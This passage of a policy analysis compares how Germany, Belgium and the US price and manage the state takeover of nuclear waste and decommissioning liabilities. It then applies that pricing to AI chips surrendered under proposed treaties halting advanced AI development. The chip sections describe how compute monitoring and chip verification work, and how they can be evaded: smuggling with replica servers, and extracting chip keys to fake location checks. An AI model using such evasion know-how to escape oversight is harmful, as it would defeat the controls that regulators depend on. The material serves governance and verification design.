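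If KENFO has exactly enough, the final settlement was a good deal for the state, which received the full cost of the overrun in advance and without suing anyone. In the worst scenario, if the state could have collected more than a fifth of the gap, it would have done better to keep its claim.

The companies would not have owed €39 billion at once. The top-ups might not have come due until the second half of the century, and a threshold of a fifth is low only if the companies still exist by then. In 2017, Germany could have added Swiss-style reviews to its fund to collect smaller sums sooner, although its last reactors had less than six years left to run.

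### Hedera's first year

Belgium's settlement is just as final for the waste within Engie's volume credit. The state took on the investment risk along with the money. Before the transfer, the provisions company Synatom had kept the assets for waste in monetary instruments and aimed to earn at least 3% a year, the rate at which the amounts owed were rising.

A separate law created Hedera as a public institution with its own accounts. Hedera presented its 2025 results to parliament on 7 July 2026 (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, *HEDERA*, 2026). It received €12.191 billion in March 2025 for the more dangerous waste and spent fuel, and €3.620 billion on 15 October for category A waste. The total is about €260 million less than the two indexed amounts combined, because Engie's side could deduct what it had paid the waste agency NIRAS/ONDRAF since the start of 2023.

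Hedera's accounts show a profit of €5.585 billion for 2025 because it booked the whole payment as income and set only €10.501 billion against it as provisions for the waste. Hedera explains that this is not a commercial profit, and the money goes into reserves as a buffer. The buffer equals 53% of the provisions, almost the same percentage as the risk premium in the price, so the premium was still intact at the end of the year. The auditors, Deloitte, approved the accounts without reservations, and Belgium's Court of Audit planned to finish its own review by the end of 2026.

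Hedera has one source of new money that KENFO lacks. In 2025 it received €80 million in volume adjustment fees for spent fuel from the ten-year extension of Doel 4 and Tihange 3. Because the extension also creates new waste, these fees do not help pay for existing waste.

#### From cash to shares

By 18 June 2026 Hedera had €16.274 billion. About 60% was in reverse repos (short loans secured by financial assets) and in funds that use swaps linked to the S&P 500 share index. Hedera classes both as money-market investments. About 40% was in bonds issued by governments and international bodies. Hedera had also paid €150 million for a 12% stake in the car-park company Interparking.

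This cautious portfolio had earned 2.31% a year since Hedera's creation, or €411 million in total. At the 3% assumed in the price, it would have earned about €120 million more. That gap is small for a first year, but over 50 years, money earning 2.31% grows to only 71% of what it would at 3%. The Belgian premium could cover the difference for bills due in the next 63 years or so, but only if nothing else went wrong.

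Hedera therefore plans to move gradually into riskier assets. Over five years it wants to cut its bonds and cash from €16.3 billion to €5.7 billion and buy shares, private equity, real estate and stakes in Belgian and foreign companies. It reasonably argues against moving faster, because a crash in the first few years would do the most damage. KENFO made its 2022 loss five years after it started. But the plan replaces a small, certain shortfall with a chance of larger gains or losses, and no operator will cover the losses.

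| | KENFO | Hedera |
|---|---|---|
| Received from operators for the transfer | €24.1 billion in 2017 | €15.8 billion in 2025 |
| Assets in mid-2026 | About €28 billion | €16.3 billion |
| Return assumed in the price | 4.58% | 3% |
| Current target | 3.7% | 3% |
| Latest reported return | 6.2% in 2025 | 2.31% a year since creation |

#### Who looks after the money

Hedera had very few people of its own when it presented these results. Its chairman was interim, it had no finance director, and it was due to advertise for its first employee three days later. In 2025 it spent €0.6 million on pay. The Belgian Debt Agency, which manages the government's borrowing, invests the cash and bonds, and the federal investment company SFPIM handles the stakes in companies and real estate. Hedera also plans to create a wholly owned investment vehicle with outside asset managers, and expected to finish the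 legal work and appointments by the end of 2026.

Using existing agencies was probably the quickest way to manage €16 billion, and a simple portfolio does not need a large staff. The arrangement becomes riskier as the money moves into Belgian companies. A minister who wants to rescue an employer or keep a firm in Belgian hands could turn to Hedera for capital, and investments made for those reasons may earn too little. An investment committee advises on each step, and Hedera has promised strict limits on risk and concentration. Those limits will matter more than the separate accounts, which keep the government from spending the money but do not prevent bad investments.

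Belgian government bonds are safe in the ordinary sense, but a future government would have to repay them from taxes, so a fund that held too many would still depend on the taxpayers it is supposed to spare. Hedera plans to spread its bonds across countries, which reduces this problem.

Hedera has also built a computer model that simulates its investments and bills together, using 150 years of economic history. Because the bills run for more than a century, it has asked experts from the national bank and the financial regulator, who sit on the provisions commission, to help test the model. The hardest inputs to predict are non-financial ones that Hedera does not decide. Its own list includes the national waste programme, the timing of each project and the future of nuclear power in Belgium.

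## When the state is late or policy changes

A fixed payment settles what the operator owes, but the operator still depends on the state to take the waste on time. Both sides also need the policy behind the deal to last long enough to carry it out. The United States promised to start taking its utilities' spent fuel in 1998 and has still not taken any. Belgium finalized its waste agreement with Engie in March 2025, and just over a year later the two sides were negotiating a sale that could replace much of that agreement.

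### A fee in return for a date

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the US federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel from commercial reactors. The Department of Energy then signed nearly identical agreements, known as Standard Contracts, with the utilities. Each utility paid a fee into the Nuclear Waste Fund and kept its fuel safe until the department collected it. In return, the department had to begin disposing of the fuel by 31 January 1998.

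The fee started at a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* (2024). At that rate, the operator of a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time would pay about $7.9 million a year. Utilities that used more fuel paid more, so the contract didn't need a volume credit like Belgium's. But the government had promised a date before it had chosen a site.

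The 1982 law set out a process for finding two sites. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only one, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and in 2002 it approved the site. According to Bowen and Ponangi's *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (2026), Nevada's opposition has kept Congress from funding further progress since 2010. Almost 100,000 metric tons of spent fuel remain at the plants.

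### What the courts awarded

The utilities sued in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. An appeals court settled the main question, ruling that the department had broken the contract by failing to start on time. Seventeen years later, Braden ruled on a Sacramento utility's claim in *Post Trial Memorandum Opinion and Final Order*.

The courts treat this as a partial breach, so the contract remains in force and the department still has to take the fuel. The utilities keep returning to court as their storage costs grow. By early 2012 they had filed about 78 claims and obtained more than $2 billion in awards and settlements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012).

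Most of the argument is now about how much the government owes. In *Entergy Gulf States, Inc. v. USA*, Williams (2016) had only to decide the amount due to a utility that claimed $49.7 million for 1999 to 2010. *Alabama Power Company et al v USA* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2014) covered issues including equipment and alterations at three plants, and part of the fees the utilities had paid the nuclear regulator before they had dry storage. These disputes arise because damages cover only the costs the delay caused, and a utility would have needed some storage even if the department had been on time.

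A utility that wins damages for the state's delay still has the fuel. Wisconsin Electric had paid more than $215 million in disposal fees when the court awarded it about $50 million, according to Courthouse News' *DOE Fined for Failure to Remove Nuclear Fuel*. The award covered the costs of the delay, but the Department of Energy had not removed any of the company's waste.

### The end of the fee

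Utilities and state regulators sued again in 2011, this time over the fee, because the government no longer had a disposal programme. A federal appeals court in Washington found that the department had not justified the fee after suspending the Yucca Mountain project, and the department stopped collecting it in 2014.

This was fair to the utilities' customers, but it means nobody has paid in advance for disposing of the fuel used since then. The country's reactors have a capacity of nearly 100 gigawatts. Assuming they ran 90% of the time, the utilities would have paid almost $0.8 billion a year at the original rate, or roughly $9 billion by September 2025.

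The fund has plenty of money for now. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* puts receipts from commercial generators at $21.8 billion by September 2025 and the balance at $51.4 billion, largely because of investment income. In the 2025 financial year the fund earned about $1.9 billion, and the department spent about $12 million from it.

### Why taxpayers pay for the delay

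The latest official figures on damages come from the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025):

| Damages over spent fuel, at 30 September 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Paid under 45 settlements | 8.9 |
| Paid after 63 court judgments | 3.3 |
| Total paid | 12.2 |
| Still expected | 38.6 to 44.3 |
| Total | 50.8 to 56.5 |

Another 16 cases are pending. The expected total is 2.3 to 2.6 times what the utilities have paid in fees, and none of it pays for disposal.

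The damages come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court awards against the government. Congress never has to vote on them, although it must vote before the department can build anything with the Nuclear Waste Fund. The damages also don't reduce the department's own budget. Congress and the department are therefore under little financial pressure to act, while taxpayers pay for the delay and the money for disposal goes unused.

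The department's total payments rose from $11.1 billion to $12.2 billion in the year to September 2025, but the lower estimate of its remaining liability also rose, from $37.6 billion to $38.6 billion. That estimate depends on a federal interim store, because the department expects to meet its contracts once it collects fuel from the plants. In 2024 the store had only initial approval and an opening date of 2046, which would be 48 years late. Congress would have to fund it and amend the 1982 law.

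At the 2025 rate, damages until 2046 would total about $23 billion. The official estimate is much higher, probably because storage costs keep rising and the department would need many years to collect all the fuel.

### A weaker promise for new reactors

About 17 years ago the department began using an amended contract for new reactors. Bowen and Ponangi identify three changes that favour the government:

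| | Original contract | Amended contract |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Start by 31 January 1998 | Finish within 10 years after the reactor's licence expires |
| Inaction by Congress | Not listed as an excuse | Can excuse the delay if it is outside the department's control |
| Damages for delay | No fixed limit | At most $5 million a year, in 2008 dollars |

American reactors usually get a 40-year licence and a 20-year extension, so the department might not have to take any fuel from a new reactor for 70 years.

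Entergy's claim for 1999 to 2010 averaged about $4.1 million a year, which would fit under the $5 million cap, although a utility that had to build a new storage facility could exceed the cap during construction. The clause on Congress matters more because it could reduce the damages to nothing. Lack of action by Congress is also the most likely reason for a delay, as it has held up Yucca Mountain since 2010.

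The department's position is understandable, because no agency can force Congress to provide money. But the utility's contract is with the federal government, which includes Congress. The amended contract makes the utility bear the risk that Congress won't provide the money, and the utility can do even less about that than the department can. Bowen and Ponangi also object that the department did not publish the new text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and seems never to have explained its reasons. The public had been able to comment on the original text.

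### Belgium's plan to buy the reactors

Belgian policy has changed repeatedly since the phase-out law of 2003. Parliament amended the law in 2013 and 2015 to keep three reactors running for another ten years, and the 2023 agreement extended the operating lives of two others. In May 2025, two months after that agreement closed, parliament repealed the phase-out law. The government now wants to run Doel 4 and Tihange 3 until 2045, according to ABC Color's *Partidos ecologistas belgas se plantean revisar su histórico rechazo a la energía* (2026).

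In late April 2026 the government and Engie announced talks on a state purchase of all seven reactors, five of which had closed. The proposed deal includes staff, nuclear subsidiaries and the duty to dismantle the plants.

Dismantling stopped immediately. The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors* reports that workers were about to remove key control equipment from Tihange 1, which people in government saw as one of the best candidates for a restart. Belgium agreed to compensate Engie for decommissioning costs incurred during the talks. The pause kept a restart possible, but restarting the closed reactors may be expensive. Erkul Dayanc (2026) cites an estimate in *Le Monde* of €3 billion to €4 billion.

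The two sides first aimed to agree on the main terms by 1 October, then moved the date to 4 November and later to 12 December. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) quotes their joint statement, in which they cited "significant differences", particularly over the valuation. On 1 December *Engie Aktie*, a German stock-market report, still gave 12 December as the date for an agreement. Even if they agree on the main terms by then, a final contract could take years, as the previous one took three.

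Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover, according to newspaper reports summarised in The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The state would decide how to calculate Engie's compensation. Engie could challenge the amount in court, but the government could go ahead with its plans for the reactors in the meantime. A later article, The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal*, says a compulsory takeover may be unrealistic, so the drafts may be useful mainly as pressure on Engie.

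### How dismantling changes the sale price

A buyer who takes over the dismantling will pay less for the reactors, unless the seller also hands over enough money for the work. In simplified form:

Sale price = V + A − (1 + p) × D

V is the value of the reactors and other business assets. A is the money or investments that Engie hands over for dismantling, D is the present value of the expected dismantling cost, and p is the risk premium. If the result is negative, Engie has to pay Belgium to take the plants.

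Engie has set aside €8.7 billion for decommissioning and disputes projections that the work could cost nearly €3 billion more. The table assumes, hypothetically, that the reactors and other assets are worth €2 billion and that Engie hands over the full €8.7 billion:

| Expected dismantling cost | Price with no premium | Price with Germany's 35.47% premium |
|---|---|---|
| €8.7 billion | Belgium pays €2.0 billion | Engie pays €1.1 billion |
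| €11.7 billion | Engie pays €1.0 billion | Engie pays €5.2 billion |

The price varies by about €7 billion, although the reactors are worth the same in every case. This could explain why the valuation is so difficult, especially as the ageing reactors reportedly have limited market value. A premium at the German rate would cost Engie about as much as losing the argument over the €3 billion.

Engie can argue that it shouldn't pay a premium to a government that itself stopped the work and may restart some of the plants. The government can answer that it would be taking on uncapped costs, and that Engie profited from the plants while they ran. The government's argument is stronger for plants that will stay closed. But if a later government decision makes dismantling more expensive, the state should bear the increase.

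Delaying dismantling does not reduce the cost much. Suppose Tihange 1 accounts for a seventh of the €8.7 billion, or about €1.2 billion, and a restart postpones its dismantling by 20 years. With a discount rate of 3% and cost inflation of 2%, the present value of the dismantling cost falls by about 18%, or €0.2 billion.

A compulsory purchase would be even harder to price. A state normally pays the owner when it expropriates property, but here the fair price may be negative. A law that took the plants and made Engie pay the state would probably lead to a long lawsuit. If the law instead left Engie liable for dismantling, the state would do the work while Engie paid for it.

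### What would happen to the waste cap

Neither side appears to have announced what would happen to the cap on Engie's waste costs. Hedera already holds the €15 billion, and a sale wouldn't by itself require Belgium to return any of it. But the cap also divides the remaining costs between the state and Electrabel, which still has to condition the waste and pay for any volume above its credit. If the state bought Electrabel's nuclear business, it would be responsible for both shares.

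The volume adjustment fee would then mostly move money from one public body to another. Engie would no longer owe it, so the sale price should include the fees Engie would otherwise have expected to pay. For example, if Electrabel were going to exceed its July 2023 credit for spent fuel by 5%, or about 780 metres of repository tunnel, those terms imply that Engie would avoid roughly €260 million to €525 million in fees, in 2022 money. The same applies to the cost of repacking waste that fails the transfer criteria, and to Engie's guarantee of both the fees and the dismantling.

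Belgium would have good reason to keep the fee even if it owned the plants. The volume credits do not cover waste from longer operation, and a restarted reactor would produce more of it. If the government waived the fee because it would only be paying itself, Hedera would be left with extra waste and no extra money. The cap could still matter for the minority owners from the EDF group, unless they sold their shares as well.

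### Contract terms for delay

A transfer date protects the operator better if it does not depend on a repository that may never open. Germany took over the existing fuel stores on a fixed date, so the delay to its repository costs the state's fund money but does not leave operators with the fuel. The US contracts could have required the Department of Energy to take ownership of the fuel at the plants in 1998 and pay the utilities to look after it. The regulator would then have needed clear rules on who was responsible for safety, but the utilities would not have had to prove their storage costs in court.

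An agreed daily or yearly payment for delay would have a similar effect. It should rise with inflation and cover at least the operator's actual cost of storage, so that the operator doesn't pay for part of the state's delay.

Even full compensation may not make the state act on time. Suppose ten sites each spend €10 million a year on storage while they wait for a €10 billion repository. At Belgium's 3% discount rate and 2% cost inflation, postponing the repository by a year saves the state about €97 million in present value. Full damages would cost it €100 million, only about €3 million more than it saves. If the contract capped damages at €5 million per site, the state would gain about €47 million by waiting.

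If the ministry responsible for the delay had to pay the damages from its own budget, it would have a reason to hurry, but operators would then depend on parliament to keep that budget large enough. The Judgment Fund protects the utilities from that risk. A better arrangement would pay operators automatically and then deduct the cost from the ministry's budget.

Inaction by the legislature should not excuse the state. A contract can reasonably excuse delays caused by war or natural disaster, but if it also excuses delays caused by the legislature's failure to provide money, the operator has paid for a service that the state can decide not to deliver.

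### Contract terms for a change of law

When a government reverses the policy behind a transfer, it should pay the difference between the new cost and a baseline that both sides recorded at the start. The 2023 Belgian agreement did this for dismantling costs caused by the life extension. The rule should not cover every new law. If payroll taxes rise for all companies, for example, an operator still responsible for dismantling should bear the increase, as any other employer would.

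A single payment cannot solve the problem raised by the 2026 suspension of dismantling work, which will have lasted more than seven months by 12 December. Nobody yet knows whether Engie will have to resume the work. A contract should set a maximum length for such a pause, provide for the cost of idle staff and contractors, and extend the operator's deadlines by the time lost. Without these terms, a government could keep a closed plant available for years while the operator's costs rose.

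Only the party that did not cause a change should be able to reopen the price, and only for the costs the change affects. The panel that settles disputes over Belgium's transfer criteria already works under a similar limit.

Such limits are especially useful in a package deal. The stalled talks could reopen the guaranteed electricity price for Doel 4 and Tihange 3, which is just over €90 per megawatt-hour. When market prices are higher, the reactors' owners must pay the state the difference. Market prices averaged €174 in October 2026, so Engie has a reason to want new terms. But the parties negotiated the electricity price together with the €15 billion for waste, and if one changes, the side that loses will want to change the other.

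A contract cannot stop parliament from passing a compulsory purchase law, but it can set a compensation formula that deducts the dismantling costs, and it can name an independent valuer. Parliament could still pass a law with a different formula, but Engie would then have an agreed figure to show the court.

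## What a state would take on with surrendered AI chips

Nuclear operators hand over waste that nobody wants to own, but surrendered AI chips would be valuable, easy to carry, and still capable of the work that an agreement forbids. Several groups have published drafts and verification plans describing what would happen to the hardware.

### What the main draft agreement would do with chips

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation warning that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of such AI. Members would limit the computation used to train AI models, restrict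 some research and monitor AI chips.

The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia processor. A set of chips with more power than 16 H100s counts as a covered cluster if the chips share a site, have a fast connection or work together over a network. Members must keep covered clusters in facilities that they have declared to the coalition's technical body and that inspectors can visit. Smaller sets may stay outside these facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would reach the limit.

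The limit of 16 follows from how long training takes. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. An owner just below the limit could therefore train small models freely, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

Members would have 120 days to find their covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them, with serial numbers where available. An appendix has a slower timetable, in which governments would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day but have two years to register those between 16 and 100. This timetable is more believable because small clusters are hard to find. A state that took in chips would probably receive most of them early and the rest in small lots over several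 years.

The draft lets owners keep their property. Chips in large data centres can stay there and continue running existing AI models under supervision. Owners of small clusters may have to move their hardware into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Some chips would still end up switched off or destroyed. A cluster must be switched off if inspectors cannot establish what it is doing, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. The coalition can require a member that breaks the rules to give up hardware. A member that withdraws must send its covered clusters out of the country or make them permanently unusable.

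The number of chips a state would have to store depends on how strict the agreement is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, considers limits on new training runs that range from a mild slowdown to a complete stop. Under a mild limit, most chips would stay in use. A complete stop could leave governments with warehouses full of chips, particularly if nobody could verify that running existing models was safe.

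### Finding the chips and checking that they are real

About 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide, according to the research group Epoch AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to test whether such agreements are enforceable. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents is usually visible from space because of its cooling equipment, but one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

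Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers only AI accelerators, the specialised processors in data centres. It leaves out consumer graphics cards and older chips that lack built-in security. But owners would probably be most willing to surrender their oldest hardware, so a state would receive many chips whose identity cannot be verified electronically. Its inspectors would then depend more on physical checks and sales records.

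Inspection needs no new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work concludes that inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection, including visits to chip storage sites, as deployable now, though inspections need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A state that checked only the labels and serial numbers on surrendered chips could guard replicas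 for years while the real chips ran elsewhere.

A better test is to switch the chip on and verify its identity using the unique cryptographic key that modern AI chips contain. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then powering on the chips to confirm them. A state could make this test one of its transfer criteria, so that the owner stayed responsible for a chip until it passed.

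### Who would pay

None of these proposals says who would pay to store or destroy surrendered chips over the long term. The MIRI draft comes closest, since members of the coalition's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the coalition's regular budget. That budget would presumably pay for the technical body's staff, but the draft does not mention warehouses, guards or shredding.

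The payments it does mention mostly go to the owners. Governments could buy chips outright, offer subsidised electricity to owners who move them into monitored facilities, or buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them. If the US government took chips by force, the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate the owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial problems out of their analysis. Avellar and Grunewald write mainly about export controls. They assign each task to the US export control agency, the exporter or an outside auditor, but they estimate running costs only for remote location checks. MIRI's summary does not discuss payment.

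In Germany and Belgium, operators paid the state because the waste had no value to offset the cost of looking after it. A new AI chip has a high resale value, so the state might owe its owner money even after deducting storage costs. An old chip could be worth less than the cost of guarding it. Who pays could therefore depend on the chip's age, unlike with spent fuel.

### Three duties with different costs

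A state could store surrendered chips, supervise their use or destroy them. These duties differ most in how long they last and whether the chips can still earn money.

| | Sealed storage | Monitored use | Verified destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the chips | Switched off | Running permitted work | Permanently unusable |
| Main tasks | Intake tests, data removal, guarding, stock checks | Inspection, cameras, power and network measurements, checks on declared work | Identification, data removal, supervised shredding, certificate, recycling |
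| Main danger | Theft | Forbidden training | Replicas and salvaged parts |
| Income from the chips | None | Continues | None |
| End of the duty | When the agreement ends or the chips are destroyed | When the agreement ends or the chips are retired | At certification |

#### Sealed storage

Someone has to remove the data before the hardware goes into storage. Unlike the memory attached to an AI processor, the drives in a server keep their contents when the power goes off, and they may hold AI models, trade secrets or customer records. The proposals do not cover data on surrendered hardware. The simplest rule would require owners to remove or erase the drives before handover, so that the state never becomes responsible for their contents.

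Guarding would be the largest regular cost. A single post staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave. If each costs a hypothetical $100,000 a year, a site with four posts would spend $2 million a year on guards. Entergy claimed about $4.1 million a year for storing spent fuel, a similar order of magnitude. That figure includes safety equipment that chips do not need, but chips would be easier to steal than a fuel cask.

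These costs rise slowly with the number of chips. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, so $2 million a year for guards would be less than 1% of that. A store with 500 chips might need nearly as many guards as one with 10,000. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can order members to consolidate their chips further if there are too many sites to monitor, which would also save money.

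Even a small theft could defeat the purpose of storage. Three standard servers with eight H100s each exceed the limit for an unmonitored cluster, and they would have cost only about $750,000 in 2025. The draft makes each member responsible for keeping covered clusters in declared facilities, but it does not settle who compensates the owner of stolen chips. If the state runs the storage site, it should normally bear that loss, because the owner does not control the guards.

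Checking a random sample reveals large thefts much more easily than small ones. Suppose a store holds 10,000 chips and thieves have replaced 100 of them with replicas. Inspectors who test 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one replica. If the thieves replaced only 17, just enough for a covered cluster, the inspectors would need to test about 1,600 for the same chance. Seals and cameras therefore protect against small thefts more cheaply than repeated testing.

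The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, offers a rough guide to the cost of international inspection. Its regular budget for verification is roughly €150 million a year. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 nuclear facilities that it monitors, so the average is about €0.2 million per facility. A chip store would probably cost more to inspect, because many nuclear sites receive inspectors only a few times a year.

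#### Monitored use

Chips in use need closer supervision, because inspectors must know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. The MIRI draft allows cameras, on-site inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of the work operators declare. The technical body could also limit the speed of connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

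Each site could need only a few staff. The US nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. If each inspector cost a hypothetical $250,000 a year, the same arrangement would cost $500,000 a year per data centre. Two inspectors would not cover nights, however, and a large site with military customers might need a bigger team from two governments that do not trust each other.

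Location checks are much cheaper. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes, which shows the maximum distance the chip could be from the server. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a worldwide network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Divided among 20.2 million chips, the network would cost 12 to 62 cents per chip each year.

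The method works only when a chip has power and a network connection, so it is useless for chips stored unplugged in a warehouse. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could also extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location.

Electricity is the largest running cost of monitored use. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. At a hypothetical $80 per megawatt-hour, it would spend about $7 million a year on power, several times the cost of the guards or inspectors above. Whoever uses the chips should pay this bill, since they receive the income. The state would take on a large liability only if it promised cheap electricity, as the draft suggests it might, or if it had to keep running a data centre after the owner went bankrupt.

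#### Verified destruction

The MIRI draft requires members to destroy chips under supervision, by a method the technical body has approved, and to submit a certificate. It leaves the method to a later annex. Nobody may salvage or resell components without permission. Only three main manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory, so a government that wanted to build chips in secret could use memory salvaged from old ones. It is unclear whether the rule would let recyclers recover metal from shredded chips, but the metal would be worth very little compared with the price of a working chip.

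The draft does not estimate the cost of destruction, but labour is unlikely to make it expensive. If a supervised team costs $10,000 a day and destroys 1,000 chips a day, labour costs $10 per chip. At 100 chips a day, it costs $100 per chip. The main expense is losing chips that could have done permitted work, since an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025.

Destruction would be routine even under an agreement that let most chips keep running. If owners retired a fifth of the world's 20.2 million chips each year, the coalition would have to certify the destruction of about 4 million, or 11,000 a day. Chips would need guards until they were destroyed, so a shortage of inspectors would leave more chips to store.

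Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing chips and decided against it. If the coalition also shut down chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, which would give others time to respond. But everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is reliable enough that the chips can be kept. Governments that trust monitoring less would have a stronger reason to destroy them.

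### How long stored chips stay dangerous

The state's duty ends if it destroys the chips, but storing them has no obvious end date. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and anticipates a halt that could last for decades. It would lift the restrictions only after researchers had learned to make very capable AI safe and had a record of success lasting several years. A state that accepted chips for storage would therefore need to budget for it without knowing how long it would last.

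In normal markets, old chips lose value quickly. Scher and colleagues put the usual life cycle of an AI chip at a few years, and newer designs do more work for the same electricity. If that continued, a thief or a hostile government would have less reason to want a ten-year-old chip, and the state could eventually post fewer guards or destroy the stock at little cost to the owners.

Wear would remove the danger much more slowly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, 91% of a fleet would still work after 20 years. The study covered fairly new chips in constant use, so it provides little evidence about how chips fail as they age, but chips stored switched off in a dry room should suffer less from heat.

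An agreement could also stop the improvement that makes old chips obsolete. The MIRI draft bans research into more efficient AI chips and lets the Executive Council cap production at about the level needed to replace ageing chips. If new chips were no better than stored ones, the stored chips would keep more of their resale value and stay worth stealing.

Better algorithms make old chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold each year. The draft restricts this research too, but a ban on ideas is harder to enforce than a ban on factories. The table shows how long it would take for an AI model that needs 10^24 operations today, the level of the ban, to need only 10^22:

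| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until 16 H100s could train the model in a week |
|---|---|
| Threefold, the past trend | 4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years |
| 1.1-fold | 48 years |

If progress continued at its past rate, a cluster too small to need monitoring could eventually do in a week what now takes it two years. The theft of a server would then be more serious than on the day the state accepted it. Even if the ban on research worked fairly well and slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same thing would happen within the life of a typical storage contract.

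The falling resale price of old chips is a poor guide to how long the state must guard them. As Scher and colleagues argue, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and newer chips elsewhere do not reduce what the old ones can do. But guarding old chips matters less if a hostile government can easily obtain better ones, or if algorithms improve so much that ordinary computers become dangerous. Storage is most useful, and lasts longest, when an agreement stops hardware from improving and slows but does not stop research on algorithms.

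A state could limit its duty by agreeing to destroy the chips after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless both sides extended the storage. The owner would know when it would permanently lose the hardware, and the state could estimate its costs. But the governments would give up chips they might want back if the agreement ended early.

### Chemical weapons: the possessor pays

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a country must pay to destroy the chemical weapons it possesses. It must also pay for international inspectors to verify their storage and destruction, unless the convention's Executive Council decides otherwise. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections and dispute procedure on the convention but do not adopt its cost rule.

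A similar rule for chips would make each government responsible for the hardware on its territory. This would settle disputes between countries over who pays, but not disputes between a government and its companies. Chemical weapons belonged to governments, so taxpayers paid. Most AI chips belong to companies that bought them legally, so each government would have to decide whether to charge the owners, compensate them or do some of both.

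The American programme shows how far the cost of destruction can exceed the first estimate. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy its stockpile by 1994, and the army expected to spend $1.7 billion. Workers destroyed the last munitions in July 2023, 29 years late, at a cost of about $40 billion. That is more than 20 times the estimate, or about eight times if the whole estimate is adjusted for consumer price inflation from 1985 to 2023.

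If the army had been a private company and had transferred its duty to the state in 1985, neither of the European risk premiums would have come close to covering the overrun. Germany's 35.47% would have raised the payment to $2.3 billion and Belgium's 52.83% to $2.6 billion. With either premium, taxpayers would still have had to pay more than $37 billion.

Shredding chips should not run into the same problems. The army had to dismantle explosive munitions filled with nerve and mustard agents near towns. Residents and state governments objected to burning the agents, and Congress made the army develop other methods for the sites in Colorado and Kentucky. Chips contain no such poisons, and machines for shredding them already exist.

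The delay is more relevant to chips than the chemistry is. The army had to keep guarding the weapons for as long as their destruction was delayed. If the United States and China could not agree on a shredding method, or on access for each other's inspectors, chips intended for destruction would have to stay in storage. A price for destruction should therefore include some storage, and the governments that cause a delay should pay for any additional storage.

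The rule that the possessor pays has also needed exceptions. The United States helped fund Russia's destruction programme through Cooperative Threat Reduction, which it had set up to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Other countries paid for much of the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile in 2014. In both cases, the contributing governments cared more about getting rid of the weapons than about making the possessor pay the full cost. The United States and China might make the same choice about chips in a poorer country, especially if the chips would otherwise sit in a badly guarded warehouse.

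## Working out a transfer price for surrendered AI chips

Suppose AI companies in one country surrender 100,000 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, and the state agrees to look after them for a fixed sum. The European pricing formula works here too, but the published proposals give no cost per chip for storage or destruction, so most of the inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Base case | Origin |
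|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Storage and monitoring | $100 per chip per year | Assumption |
| Destruction | $100 per chip | Assumption |
| Discount rate | 3% | Belgian agreement |
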